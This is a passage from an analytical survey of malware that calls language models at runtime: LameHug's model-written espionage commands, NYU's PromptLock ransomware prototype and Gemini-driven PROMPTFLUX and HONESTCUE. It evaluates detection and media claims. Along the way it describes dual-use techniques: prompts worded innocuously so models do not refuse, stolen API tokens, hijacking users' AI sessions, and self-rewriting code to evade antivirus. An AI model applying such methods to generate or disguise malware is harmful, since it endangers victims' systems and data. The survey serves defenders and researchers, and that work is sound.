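| The attacker's server delivers the key after infection | Misses it | Can find it, unless the server also delivers the prompt |
| The attacker runs the model (PromptLock) | Misses it, if the model's server requires no key | Can find it |
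| The malware uses the victim's AI tools or logged-in session (QUIETVAULT uses the tools) | Misses it | Can find it |
| The prompt looks harmless (HONESTCUE) | Can find it, if the file holds a key and the rule covers the provider | May score it as harmless |
| Nobody uploads the file to VirusTotal | Misses it | Misses it |

Searching for prompts is the more durable of the two methods. Several of the ways an attacker can access a model leave no key in the file, but the model still needs instructions, which malware authors have so far tended to write in advance. Prompts are harder to recognise than keys, though, and encrypting them hides them from a simple search.

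If the key is delivered after infection, the malware has to contact the attacker's server, a connection that Sims designed BlackMamba to avoid. But the attacker can then replace a cancelled key, as PROMPTSPY's operators can. An analyst may not always be able to tell how a program gets its key. In a case involving Hugging Face that Intezer examined, it was unclear whether the malware carried its access token or registered for one while running.

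Malware that used a stolen login session would leave even less to find, because it would need no key of its own. When a person logs in to an AI service, their computer stores a token that keeps them logged in. If malware used this token, the provider would receive requests from a genuine customer's account. Cancelling the session would stop the misuse on that computer but not on any other infected computer.

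VirusTotal also gives a distorted sample of malware. Espionage programs may reach only a few victims, who may never discover the file or may prefer not to share it. Experiments can be overrepresented because their authors may upload them to see whether antivirus products detect them. Unit 42 drew its 405 AI-related samples partly from VirusTotal, and only 12 of them had appeared on customers' computers. A search of VirusTotal can therefore prove that a program exists, but it is weak evidence of how often attackers use such programs.

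Later searches have produced larger totals, but these do not show that malware like MalTerminal has spread. The security company Arctic Wolf counted more than 22,000 files that matched its AI-related rules between February 2025 and February 2026. Those rules also covered code that a model had apparently written in advance, so the total includes programs that never contact a model. SentinelLABS's rule matched thousands of programs that could contact a model but were not malware. Searching for model addresses also produces false matches. The trojan that Akamai investigated used an address that resembled a model's, but it sent no key, so a search for keys would have correctly excluded it.

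## LameHug: model-written commands in an espionage campaign

LameHug turned up in emails to Ukrainian government bodies. It is a fairly simple Python program that steals documents and information about the victim's computer. A language model writes the Windows commands for both tasks while the program runs. Ukrainian investigators and Google attribute LameHug to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. It is the earliest known case of malware querying a model in a live operation, whereas MalTerminal was found in a repository of suspicious files, with no sign that anyone had used it. There is no public evidence that querying the model made the LameHug operation more successful.

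### The emails and the disguises

On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, learned of suspicious emails circulating among executive bodies. The emails appeared to come from an official at the relevant ministry. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), the sender used a compromised email account. In *Analyzing LAMEHUG*, a study for the network-security company Cato Networks, Simonovich (2025) adds that the emails were sent through a commercial VPN service, which hides where a user is connecting from.

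The attachment was a ZIP archive whose name translates as "Attachment.pdf.zip". It contained a file with the same name but ending in .pif, an old Windows extension for files that run as programs. Anyone who opened this file expecting a PDF started LameHug.

The malware carries a PDF inside it and opens it on the victim's screen. Li and Moutos wrote in *What Is LameHug?*, an analysis for the security company ThreatLocker, that they did not know why. Researchers at Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, extracted the PDF, found that its text was aimed at a government agency, and concluded, convincingly, that it was there to make the attachment look genuine. A victim who opened an attachment and saw nothing might well have reported it.

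CERT-UA published its advisory on 17 July. Its parent agency, SSSCIP, published an English account, *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), on 28 July.

During the investigation, CERT-UA also found at least two other variants, including one disguised as an "uncensored" AI image generator. This variant accepts a description from the user and fetches a picture from an image model through Hugging Face, while a second process steals data in the background. The image feature gives the malware some cover, because a user who has just requested an AI picture has no reason to be surprised by a connection to an AI company.

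It is unclear how the image generators were distributed. Splunk's researchers, citing CERT-UA, write that phishing emails carried them, but CERT-UA's advisory links only the .pif file to the emails.

### Attribution to APT28

CERT-UA linked the campaign to APT28 with moderate confidence. SSSCIP repeated that assessment and described the group as controlled by Russian special services. *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that CERT-UA did not give its reasons.

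In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group named APT28 as the user of the malware, which it calls PROMPTSTEAL, and expressed no uncertainty. It said it had discovered the malware in June, before CERT-UA heard about the emails. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, treats LAMEHUG and PROMPTSTEAL as the same program and also attributes it to APT28. The entry relies on earlier reports, so it adds no independent support.

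Google's earlier discovery suggests that it did not simply adopt CERT-UA's conclusion. Agreement between two organisations with different sources of data is reasonable evidence, although neither published its reasons, so outsiders cannot check them. The targets also fit APT28, which Li and Moutos note tends to avoid former Soviet countries except Ukraine. However, other Russian groups also attack Ukrainian ministries.

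APT28 remains the most likely culprit, though the code gives a slight reason for doubt. Simonovich found that it lacks the sophisticated evasion techniques usually associated with APT28. He took this as a sign that the group was experimenting, but a less capable group would also write simple code.

### How LameHug gets its commands

LameHug contains two hard-coded prompts. It uses the first to request commands that list the computer's hardware, running programs, services and network settings, along with information about the organisation's Windows domain (its central directory of users and computers), and save everything to a text file. It uses the second to request commands that copy Office, PDF and text files from the user's Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders to the folder containing that text file. Both prompts include an instruction to return only commands, without formatting.

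The program sends the prompts through Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The web addresses Simonovich recovered indicate that Hugging Face passed these requests to the company Hyperbolic and the image requests to another company, Nebius. LameHug runs the commands it receives without checking them, then uploads the text file and the copied documents to a server the attackers control.

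Like HONESTCUE's prompt, neither looks especially malicious. An administrator might make the same requests, so the model had little cause to refuse.

Splunk's researchers intercepted the model's answers, which relied on standard Windows administration tools. Simonovich reproduces an answer to the first prompt that CERT-UA had documented. In it, the model added a good deal of detail to what the prompt had specified. The answer contains about 20 queries, including eight about the Windows domain, which the prompt had mentioned only briefly.

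Those eight queries also show the risk of running untested commands. They need a tool that Microsoft includes with its server software and offers as an optional extra, but ordinary office computers usually don't have it. On a computer without the tool, the queries would fail, and LameHug would not report the failure to the model or request replacement commands.

### Versions and access tokens

The variants differ mainly in their disguise and in how they send data out. Li and Moutos compared an older version with a newer one:

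| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise | AI image generator | PDF document |
| Prompts in the file | Readable text | Encoded in Base64 |
| Upload | File-transfer login written into the code | Web page that accepts files, with no login in the code |

The newer version matches the one in the July emails. Google's description of the malware it found in June matches the older version, and Google reported that later samples added obfuscation and changed the command-and-control method. The attackers therefore probably began with the image generators and moved to the PDF by July, although nobody has published build dates.

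Some of these changes are sensible, because a login written into the code lets anyone who analyses the file try to connect to the attackers' server, and readable prompts reveal what the malware is for. But Base64 is easy to reverse, so it hides the prompts only from a simple text search.

The program also needs access tokens, Hugging Face's name for API keys. Simonovich counted about 270 of them. Intezer was unsure whether LameHug carries any, because Splunk's analysis did not report any Hugging Face credentials. Simonovich's count is the better evidence, since Splunk's analysis may have left the tokens out.

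Google judged that the tokens were probably stolen. VentureBeat reported the theft as fact, but Google's wording is safer because nobody has identified the tokens' owners. Theft is plausible because leaked tokens are common. The attackers could also have opened free accounts, although opening 270 would have taken some effort.

If the malware can switch between tokens, having so many would let it keep working after Hugging Face cancelled some. But the tokens also make the file detectable by the kind of key search that Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro ran.

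### The same program with fixed commands

The attackers could have built LameHug without having it query a model as it ran. They could have written the commands for the two tasks themselves, or had Qwen write them in advance, and put them in the file. The disguise and the upload code could have stayed the same.

| | Fixed commands | LameHug |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, folders and types of document | Fixed | Fixed |
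| Order of the two tasks | Fixed | Fixed |
| Wording of the commands | The same in every run | Can vary between runs |
| How data leaves the computer | Fixed upload code and server | Fixed upload code and server |
| What a file scan can find | Commands, upload code, server address | Prompts, tokens, model's address, upload code, server address |
| Testing before release | The author can test the exact commands | The author can test only sample answers |
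| Outside services it needs | The attackers' server | The attackers' server, Hugging Face and a working token |

The model affects how LameHug carries out its tasks, but not which tasks it carries out. Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at the non-profit research organisation MITRE, called the operation "fairly primitive" in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* and said that the malware had no "intelligent control", because its operators had scripted all the decisions.

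Russo was less accurate about what a file scan would find. He said it would not reveal any malicious payload or code for sending data out. A scan would miss the commands, but Simonovich and Splunk's researchers both found the upload code and the server's address in the file. The older version also contained the server's username and password. A defender could search for any of these.

Splunk's researchers describe LameHug as adapting its behaviour to evade detection, but their own analysis does not support this. The prompts are the same on every computer and give the model no information about the machine or its security software. The answers may vary because language models usually choose their words partly at random, but this variation is not a response to the computer being attacked. The researchers also list credentials among the things LameHug steals. Neither prompt requests them, so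 the malware would take a password only if the user had saved it in a document.

The cloud-security company Wiz reviewed LameHug and three other cases in *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* and concluded that the attackers gained nothing they could not have had by generating the code in advance. They could then have tested the code and avoided leaving a record of their requests with an AI company. Wiz adds that the model-written code failed in a number of the cases, sometimes because the model refused, but does not attribute any such failure to LameHug.

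### Why the attackers used a model

Evasion is the most common explanation. Simonovich argues, as others do, that signatures fail against commands written during the attack and that the traffic looks legitimate. Wiz suggests that varied commands could also get past rules written for one exact sequence.

This is partly true, but the advantage is small. The attackers could have encoded fixed commands just as they encoded the prompts, which would also have hidden them from a simple file scan. Varied wording helps only against rules that match particular wording. Splunk published 14 detections for LameHug, and most detect actions such as listing a computer's hardware or copying large numbers of documents. These would work equally well against fixed commands. The rules may produce false alarms with either version, because administrators perform some of the same actions.

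The query also gives defenders something extra to look for. One of Splunk's rules flags script interpreters and command-line programs that contact Hugging Face. An organisation that does not use Hugging Face could block it, which would leave LameHug without commands but would not stop a version with fixed commands.

Saving labour is a weaker explanation. The attackers needed Windows commands for only two tasks, and they could have avoided looking them up by asking the model once and pasting the answers into the program. Querying the model on every victim's computer would save more work if it tailored its answers to each machine, but LameHug doesn't send it the information it would need to do that.

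Simonovich thinks that APT28 was testing the technique, and he gives five reasons:

- The code is simple.
- The attackers made little effort to hide their use of an AI service.
- They took few precautions in general, using easily recognised prompts and a public service.
- Russia has often tried out its cyber capabilities in Ukraine.
- The variants send data out in different ways, which suggests experimentation.

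None of these five points is strong evidence alone. Attackers sometimes use simple code because it is easy to replace, and they routinely change how malware sends data out. Russia would want Ukrainian government documents whether or not this was a trial, because the two countries are at war. But together with the lack of any clear practical benefit, the points make a trial more likely than the other explanations. Russo also called the campaign a pilot, and Wiz's review suggested that attackers in these early cases were using AI mainly for its novelty.

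Simonovich calls LameHug a proof of concept. The term is misleading if it means a program with no sign of use against victims, because the emails went to real officials and the malware could steal their documents. APT28 could have been testing a new technique and spying at the same time.

The technique was not hard to invent. Russo said his team had built a nearly identical prototype in its laboratory. He had worried that an audience would take the work for science fiction, until CERT-UA reported a real example.

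### Results, and the claim to be first

Neither CERT-UA nor Google reported how many people opened the malware or which documents the attackers obtained. SSSCIP wrote that LameHug searches for documents and then sends them out, but this describes how the program works and doesn't confirm a theft. Google lists the malware as "observed in operations", which means that attackers used it, but not necessarily that they succeeded.

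The evidence that the model helped is weaker still. Splunk's interception shows that Qwen returned relevant commands, so the design could work. Showing that it worked better than fixed commands would require testing both versions against the same security products, and none of the analysts reported such a test. Records held by the AI companies might at least show how often LameHug requested commands, and Wiz thought such records likely existed.

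Several sources call LameHug the first malware of its kind, but they mean different things. MITRE's claim that it is the first known malware to build AI into its attack workflow is too broad, because BlackMamba, and probably MalTerminal, did this in 2023. Google claims only that APT28's use of LameHug was its "first observation of malware querying an LLM deployed in live operations". That fits the available evidence, since neither BlackMamba nor MalTerminal is known to have been used in an attack. Google can only report what it has seen, so an earlier operation could still come to light.

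## PromptLock: a university prototype taken for real ransomware

PromptLock is a ransomware prototype that has a language model write most of its code while it runs. Researchers at New York University (NYU) built it for an academic paper and uploaded copies to VirusTotal. The Slovak security company ESET found them there in August 2025 without knowing who had written them. Malware that queried a model was already in use, since LameHug had reached Ukrainian officials the month before. But there is no sign that anyone used PromptLock against a victim, although several headlines implied that someone had.

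### From upload to correction

Anton Cherepanov, a malware researcher at ESET, was doing his daily check of new VirusTotal uploads on 25 August when he found a program uploaded from the United States. ESET named it PromptLock and announced it the next day. ESET (2025) called it the "first known AI-powered ransomware" and listed seven files, four for Linux and three for Windows.

ESET wrote in the same announcement that it had not seen PromptLock in an attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. The program's function for destroying files seemed to be missing. Its ransom instructions included a Bitcoin address that, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*, appears to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's anonymous creator, so a victim's payment would not have reached the attacker. Cherepanov told CyberScoop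 that ESET's telemetry, the data its products send back from customers' computers, showed no sign of PromptLock in use. In an interview published by ESET, he said that the current version "does not pose a serious threat".

The NYU researchers then contacted ESET. Md Raz, a doctoral student and lead author of their paper, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded the program during final testing. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* adds that they had not clearly marked it as academic work. ESET learned of the program's origin two days after the announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, and added a public note on 3 September. In the note, ESET stood by its claim to have found the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

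PromptLock was probably not the first program written to generate ransomware with a language model, although it was the first that a security company announced. MalTerminal, which became public later in September, can have GPT-4 write ransomware and probably dates from 2023.

### What the headlines dropped

ESET's press release of 27 August is headlined "ESET discovers PromptLock, the first AI-powered ransomware", though ESET says in the bullet points underneath that it considers the program a proof of concept. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* says in its subheading that "hackers" have found a practical use for local AI models. TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* includes "why we should all be worried" in its headline, although the article calls PromptLock a proof of concept.

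CyberScoop's first report opened with ESET's claim to have found AI-powered ransomware "in the wild", which usually means in use against victims. ESET's doubts appeared further down. CyberInsider's article has the same phrase in its web address, but its text says that PromptLock may be an experiment. Notebookcheck was more careful and reported no signs of PromptLock targeting victims.

The timing probably made the story easier to believe. In the same week, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Many articles covered the two stories together, although that attacker had worked with an AI tool and had not released ransomware that queries a model by itself. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* corrected the record on PromptLock and noted that criminals were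 already using AI for encryption and extortion.

Some of the corrections misstated ESET's assessment. ESET had judged the program's state correctly on the first day, though it could not identify the author from the file. iTnews nevertheless reported that ESET had assessed the files as functional ransomware from malicious actors. Raz told The Hacker News that the initial alarm rested on an "erroneous belief" that the prototype was in the wild, and that this showed such systems could deceive security experts. People who read only the headlines were the most likely to have been deceived. Raz told CyberScoop that presenting PromptLock as "in the wild" had helped the story spread, and that the upload had been lucky.

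The mistake also persisted after the correction. About a year after the discovery, Dongaonkar analysed a PromptLock sample for SonicWall in *AI Meets Ransomware*. He describes the program uploading valuable files to "the attacker's infrastructure" and does not mention NYU. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, correctly attributes PromptLock to NYU and classifies the case as a hazard because it caused no harm.

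Analysts can usually work out from a file on VirusTotal what a program is meant to do, but to show that anyone was attacked, they need other evidence, such as an infected computer or the email that delivered the malware. CERT-UA had such emails for LameHug. For PromptLock, ESET had the date and country of an upload. ESET's telemetry showed no sign of PromptLock, which made an attack less likely, but it covers only computers that run ESET's products.

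### How PromptLock works

Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, describe a program written in Go, a language that makes it easy to build one program for several operating systems. It contains fixed prompts for four stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The model writes code that identifies the computer and lists the user's files.
2. **Leverage.** The model picks out files that look sensitive, then writes code to read them.
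3. **Launch.** The model chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy those files and writes the code to do it.
4. **Notification.** The model drafts a ransom note that refers to what the program found.

The generated code is in Lua, a small scripting language often built into other programs. PromptLock carries a Lua interpreter, so it can run each script in memory on any system without saving it to disk. The researchers first tried including a full Go compiler, which made the program about 90 MB for each operating system. The Lua version was about 10 MB.

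After each script runs, PromptLock sends the log to the model to check whether the code worked. If it didn't, PromptLock adds the model's description of the fault to its request for a new version. EyeSpy similarly returned error messages to its model in 2023, but LameHug has no such step. This kind of retry is a simple form of feedback, which matters for whether a program counts as an AI agent.

Besides its prompts, the prototype contains the attacker's public encryption key and a prewritten upload routine that runs if the model's upload script fails. The researchers therefore overstate slightly when they write in their abstract that the prototype needs only the prompts in its file.

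PromptLock sends requests to a model that its operator provides. CyberScoop described it as a "prompt injection" attack, but that term normally refers to hiding instructions in material that a model is processing for somebody else, such as a web page or an email.

### Where the model runs

Reports differ on whether PromptLock's language model runs on the victim's computer. ESET wrote that the program uses gpt-oss:20b "locally via the Ollama API". Tom's Hardware took this to mean that the AI runs on the infected machine, and Notebookcheck concluded that there would be no external traffic to track. CyberInsider wrote that PromptLock connects to a server the attacker controls, but also that it generates code offline.

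The model runs on a separate server. ESET clarified to The Hacker News that PromptLock does not download the model, and that an attacker can instead set up a proxy or tunnel from the victim's network to a machine running Ollama. The NYU paper confirms that in the experiments Ollama ran on one computer and the ransomware on another, connected by a local network. The ransomware sent its requests to a gateway, a small relay program that passed them on and logged them. The researchers note that the gateway and the model could both run on an attacker's command-and-control server.

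"Local" therefore meant that the model was not a commercial service. The infected computer still has to contact the model's server, and defenders can detect or block that connection. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* reports that the two samples it lists contain fixed server addresses. Blocking those addresses would cut the program off from the model and from the destination for stolen files.

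The main reason for this arrangement is the model's size. OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b takes up about 14 GB, roughly 1,400 times as much as PromptLock, and the larger gpt-oss:120b takes up about 65 GB. To use a model on the victim's computer, the malware would have to download it unnoticed, store it and run it fast enough to be useful. The smaller model needs a graphics processor with about 16 GB of memory, according to Splunk, and the larger one needs data-centre hardware with 80 GB. Splunk considered a download of this size unfeasible for malware and took the choice of model as a hint that PromptLock was research.

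Splunk's researchers ran the sample on more ordinary hardware, a virtual machine with 16 GB of memory, and redirected its requests to a copy of Ollama that they had set up. The model answered so slowly that requests timed out. The researchers had to extract the prompts and submit them by hand, and the encryption script they got back needed small corrections before it worked. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says that the program will not function outside a laboratory. Splunk's test fits that claim, since the sample could not complete its work even with a model supplied.

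Splunk also searched Ollama's logs for signs of attack and found 55 unusual start-ups and 90 events that it linked to exhausted resources. It interpreted these as possible evidence that PromptLock was designed to disrupt AI systems. An overloaded test machine is a much simpler explanation, and Splunk acknowledges that ordinary hardware shortages can produce the same pattern.

### The NYU experiment

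Raz and colleagues tested PromptLock on two virtual machines, one set up as a Windows 10 personal computer and the other as a Linux company server, and on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that stood in for an industrial controller. Each machine held between 200 and 500 files, including ten sensitive ones that the researchers had planted.

The researchers prepared 30 sets of files, ten for each kind of machine. The paper reports 30 runs, but it gives separate results for gpt-oss:20b and gpt-oss:120b in multiples of ten per cent, which suggests that each model processed all 30 sets. The models ran on a server with 500 GB of memory and two professional graphics processors.

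The table gives the percentage of runs in which each task succeeded, in the order personal computer, server, controller.

| Task | gpt-oss:120b | gpt-oss:20b |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the system | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 90, 90 |
| List the files | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Pick out sensitive files | 100, 90, 100 | 70, 70, 70 |
| Read those files | 20, 10, 40 | 90, 100, 90 |
| Choose an attack | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
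| Steal, encrypt or destroy (one for each machine) | 70, 90, 100 | 50, 80, 90 |
| Write the ransom note | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

The paper's text gives a success rate of 65 per cent for theft, but the two rates in its table, 70 and 50 per cent, average 60 per cent.

The figures for picking out sensitive files are harder to interpret because they conflict with the researchers' definition of success, which was finding all ten. They report that the larger model found 69 per cent of the sensitive files on average and the smaller one 63 per cent. On the controller, the larger model found only 48 per cent, yet its reported success rate was 100 per cent. The success rate probably shows only that the model returned a usable list.

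Even 69 per cent may overstate the models' ability. They chose from a list of file names, and some of the planted files had names such as "Family_SSN_List.csv" and "iCloud_Passwords_Export.csv". Real users do not always name their files so clearly. The models did worst on the controller, where important files were often configuration data whose value was less obvious from the name. The percentage also covers only the sensitive files that a model found and ignores the ordinary files it chose by mistake.

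The larger model often refused to write code that would read private files, which explains its low scores on that task. The smaller model refused less often. Refusals did not stop the attack, because the program could encrypt files without reading them. In one run that the researchers followed closely, the larger model refused the reading task but still found and encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files. The ransom note in that run was not personalised, and the larger model failed to read the files in most of its runs. Both facts seem to conflict with the paper's statement that the notes were consistently personalised, although a note could still mention file names.

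The test of choosing an attack was easy, although this looks like the most sophisticated decision. The models chose among three attacks for three kinds of machine, and the researchers expected theft for the personal computer, encryption for the server and destruction for the controller. Both models made the expected choice every time, except that the smaller one once chose theft as well as encryption. This shows that a model can recognise a type of computer and select a fitting option from a short list, but it is little evidence of how a model would plan against an organisation it knew nothing about.

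### Encryption that ran but was wrong

The smaller model's encryption code ran successfully in eight of ten attempts on the server, but only one of those eight correctly implemented the cipher specified in the prompt. Most of the others contained small mistakes, such as reversing the order of bytes. The larger model always implemented the cipher correctly.

The files ESET found were set up to use the smaller model. According to the researchers, an attacker could adapt the decryption program to most of the mistakes, but would have to work out which mistake had occurred on each victim's computer. In rare cases, the encryption might be weak or the victim's files unrecoverable.

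PromptLock uses the model to check from a log whether the code ran properly. This check can miss a script that processes every file without reporting errors but applies the wrong cipher. ChattyCaty's makers had used a stronger check, a trial decryption on the attacker's server.

### Cost and visibility

A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, which the researchers estimated would cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5. NYU's publicity, quoted by Tom's Hardware, repeated the figure. But the researchers ran PromptLock with open models, not GPT-5, partly because they expected commercial providers to block ransomware requests and suspend the accounts behind them. An attacker might therefore be unable to buy the service on which the estimate is based.

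The researchers add that open models can reduce the cost to zero. This is true of the fee for each token, but an attacker would still have to pay for a server. The zero figure also leaves out the cost of breaking into the victim's network and negotiating a ransom. The researchers argue that automation could make small victims profitable, which is plausible if tokens and programmers are the main expense, but their experiment did not measure the other costs.

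Raz and colleagues also suggest that this kind of ransomware is hard to notice. In the run they followed closely, PromptLock used less than 30 KB of network traffic per second and did not show the heavy disk activity typical of ransomware. No two pieces of code generated in the experiments were identical. Raz told CyberScoop that the uploaded program had evaded every major vendor's antivirus software.

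Disk activity was low because PromptLock encrypted only nine files in that run. A conventional program encrypting the same nine would also have caused little disk activity. The scripts vary, but Cherepanov pointed out that the program requesting them stays the same, so security products can flag it. The antivirus result applies to a file that vendors had not seen before, and ESET gave it a detection name within a day or so.

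### What the experiment left out

The researchers started PromptLock themselves on computers they controlled. They did not test how an attacker would get in, gain administrator rights, spread to other machines or keep access after a restart. Their paper's threat model also excludes attempts to evade endpoint detection products. Internet access was limited to the language model's server.

Within those limits, the result is significant because it shows that a program with fixed prompts and an openly available model can carry out each stage of a ransomware attack, from listing files to writing the note, without a person making decisions during the attack. BlackMamba had generated only one component, and its makers published no comparable measurements. But PromptLock's stages ran in a fixed order, and people had written its prompts and the instructions for checking the results. The experiment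 used a prepared machine and does not show that the program could attack a defended company.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Nobody appears to have independently repeated the NYU measurements. Replication is difficult because the team withheld many of its scripts, requests and records, fearing that attackers would use them.

*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) tested a defence against the same sequence of stages. The defence hides markers, called canaries, in documents. A proxy between the user and the model inspects each request and blocks further access if it finds a marker. In both defended runs, the proxy detected the attack while the ransomware was using the model to analyse files, before the ransomware had encrypted any.

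The result depends on who controls the proxy. A company or an AI provider could inspect requests to a hosted model this way. In PromptLock's original design, however, the researchers playing the attacker ran the gateway and the model, and a real attacker would have no reason to install the check. A company could still look for the markers in traffic leaving its network, but PromptLock encrypts its connection to the gateway, so the company would need a way to decrypt it.

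*Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) tested a small model on ordinary hardware as the controller of a remote-access trojan. The model read information about the target, issued commands and revised its plan without a cloud service or a human operator. It completed 10.9 per cent of the tasks it attempted. It did best when the answer was one step from what it had observed, and consistently failed when it had to recover from an error.

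That success rate is far below most of those in the NYU experiment, but the comparison is rough because the tasks were different. PromptLock used larger models on a powerful server and gave them narrow jobs in a fixed order. *Tiny Enough to Break In* argues that even a success rate of one in ten could be useful to an attacker who can repeat the attempt cheaply on thousands of machines. This is reasonable if failures go unnoticed, but thousands of them would give defenders many chances to detect the program.

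*From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* identifies computing requirements as one of the main barriers that have kept models out of malware files, and proposes much smaller models as a solution. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) points out that software companies now ship models with their products. Chrome includes Google's Gemini Nano, and some Windows computers have a small Microsoft model called Phi. Malware that could use one of these would not need to carry its own 14 GB model or depend on a distant server, but the model would be far less capable than the ones NYU tested.

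## PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE: code rewritten or supplied by Gemini

Google's researchers found PROMPTFLUX in June 2025 and HONESTCUE in September 2025. Both programs query Google's Gemini models while running. PROMPTFLUX's author wanted Gemini to keep rewriting the malware so that antivirus products would not recognise it. HONESTCUE has Gemini write one missing piece of code each time it runs. Nobody has come forward as the creator of either program, whereas the NYU team behind PromptLock did so within days of ESET's announcement. There is no public evidence that PROMPTFLUX or HONESTCUE reached a victim.

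### PROMPTFLUX and its disabled update

PROMPTFLUX is a dropper (a program that installs other software) written in VBScript, a Windows scripting language. When someone opens it, it unpacks and runs a decoy installer to hide its other activity. One of its file names suggests a screen recorder.

PROMPTFLUX's "Thinking Robot" module periodically asks Gemini for new code to evade antivirus software and saves the answers to a log file. Another function was supposed to update the malware with this code. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the author had commented that function out, so the computer skips it and this version saves Gemini's code without using it.

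The group also found several variants, including one meant to have Gemini rewrite the entire script every hour. Each new version has to include the API key, the decoy installer and the instructions for the next rewrite. If this worked, it would produce metamorphic code. The group explains what the prompt requests but does not report that any rewritten version ran successfully. Its summary table nevertheless describes PROMPTFLUX as saving each new version to the Windows Startup folder, as though this feature were finished.

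PROMPTFLUX also limits how often it contacts Gemini. The group took this limit and the unfinished features as signs that the author was still developing or testing the program. Without a limit, the program would have been easy for Google to notice. If 1,000 infected computers each requested a rewrite every hour, a single API key would account for 24,000 requests a day. The log of Gemini's answers also suggests testing. Unit 42 lists detailed logs among the signs of a proof of concept, since someone attacking real targets would switch them off.

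The group found no ability to compromise a victim's device or network. PROMPTFLUX does try to spread by copying itself to removable drives and to shared network folders connected to the computer. Recorded Future calls this worm-like but places the program at the lowest of its five maturity levels. This behavior is compatible with the group's finding, because a copy on a USB stick generally does nothing until someone opens it. The copies contain only the script, not Gemini, which runs on Google's servers.

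### Whether the new code would have evaded anything

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, thought that the design was poor as well as unfinished. The Hacker News (2025) reports three technical objections from a post he wrote on LinkedIn:

- The prompt assumes that Gemini knows how to evade antivirus software, which it does not.
- Nothing ensures that the new code differs from the old.
- Nothing ensures that the new code works.

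Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, told Assured Intelligence (2025) that PROMPTFLUX "doesn't work", citing the first objection. The post he relied on is now partly redacted.

The first objection is strong where a security product watches what programs do. The published descriptions of the prompts do not mention any details about which product is on the computer or what it has detected, so Gemini's changes would be guesswork. The objection is weaker where a product relies on the simplest signatures, which match one exact file, because almost any change to the file defeats them and making one requires no knowledge of antivirus software.

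As Hutchins points out, PROMPTFLUX has no safeguard against repetition, but this would probably matter little because two rewrites of a long script would rarely be identical. The bigger problem is that every version in the hourly variant needs the same API key and the same decoy. A defender could search for either unless the rewriting also disguised them differently each time.

### Why repeated rewriting is fragile

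Hutchins's third objection is the most serious. The hourly variant would rewrite itself on a victim's computer, with nobody there to test the result. Each version would be the starting point for the next, so mistakes would carry over. If a rewrite damaged the code that contacts Gemini, the cycle would end because the program could no longer request a repair. The program could also keep changing but stop spreading, if a rewrite damaged the code that copies the malware.

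Hourly rewriting could soon break the program even if the model were very reliable. If each rewrite independently had a 0.99 probability of preserving the program's function, the probability that the program still worked after *n* rewrites would be 0.99^*n*. That probability would fall to 0.79 after a day (24 rewrites) and 0.18 after a week (168 rewrites). After 69 hours, just under three days, the program would be more likely broken than working. The 0.99 figure is an assumption for illustration, since nobody has published a measured rate for PROMPTFLUX.

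The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Probability that one rewrite preserves function | Still works after a day | After a week | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.0007 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

Earlier experiments suggest that 0.99 would have been too high for the models of 2024. The survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the source code of four kinds of malware. Of the 400 variants, 211 (53 per cent) compiled into working programs. At that rate, fewer than one program in 100 would still work after eight rewrites in a row. Zimmerman and Zollikofer roughly estimated that about half of their GPT-4 worm's second rewrites failed.

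A program can also compile and still not do its job. In *LLMalMorph* (2025), researchers had a model rewrite malware, then corrected the results by hand until they compiled. Some variants still didn't do what the original did, and some of the changes that lowered detection rates also made the malware less likely to keep its function. This is a particular problem for PROMPTFLUX, which rewrites itself only to avoid detection. PROMPTFLUX is also a script, so no compiler would reject a faulty version before it replaced the old one.

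Newer models make fewer mistakes, but assuming that rewrites are independent probably still overestimates the malware's reliability. Gemini would be working from code that it had already disguised several times, which is harder to follow than the original. The decoy installer encoded in the script could also cause errors, because Gemini might have to reproduce a long string of meaningless characters exactly in every rewrite.

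This calculation is for a single copy, however. If PROMPTFLUX had infected 1,000 computers, about 185 copies would still work after a week at the assumed rate, and an attacker who did the damage on the first day might not need them to last. The author could also have added a check like ChattyCaty's, which tested each new function before using it. With a check and a saved copy of the last working version, a failed rewrite would waste an hour but do the malware no other harm. The prompt in the hourly variant includes instructions on what to preserve, but Gemini may not follow them and cannot run the script to check.

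### A model with an end date

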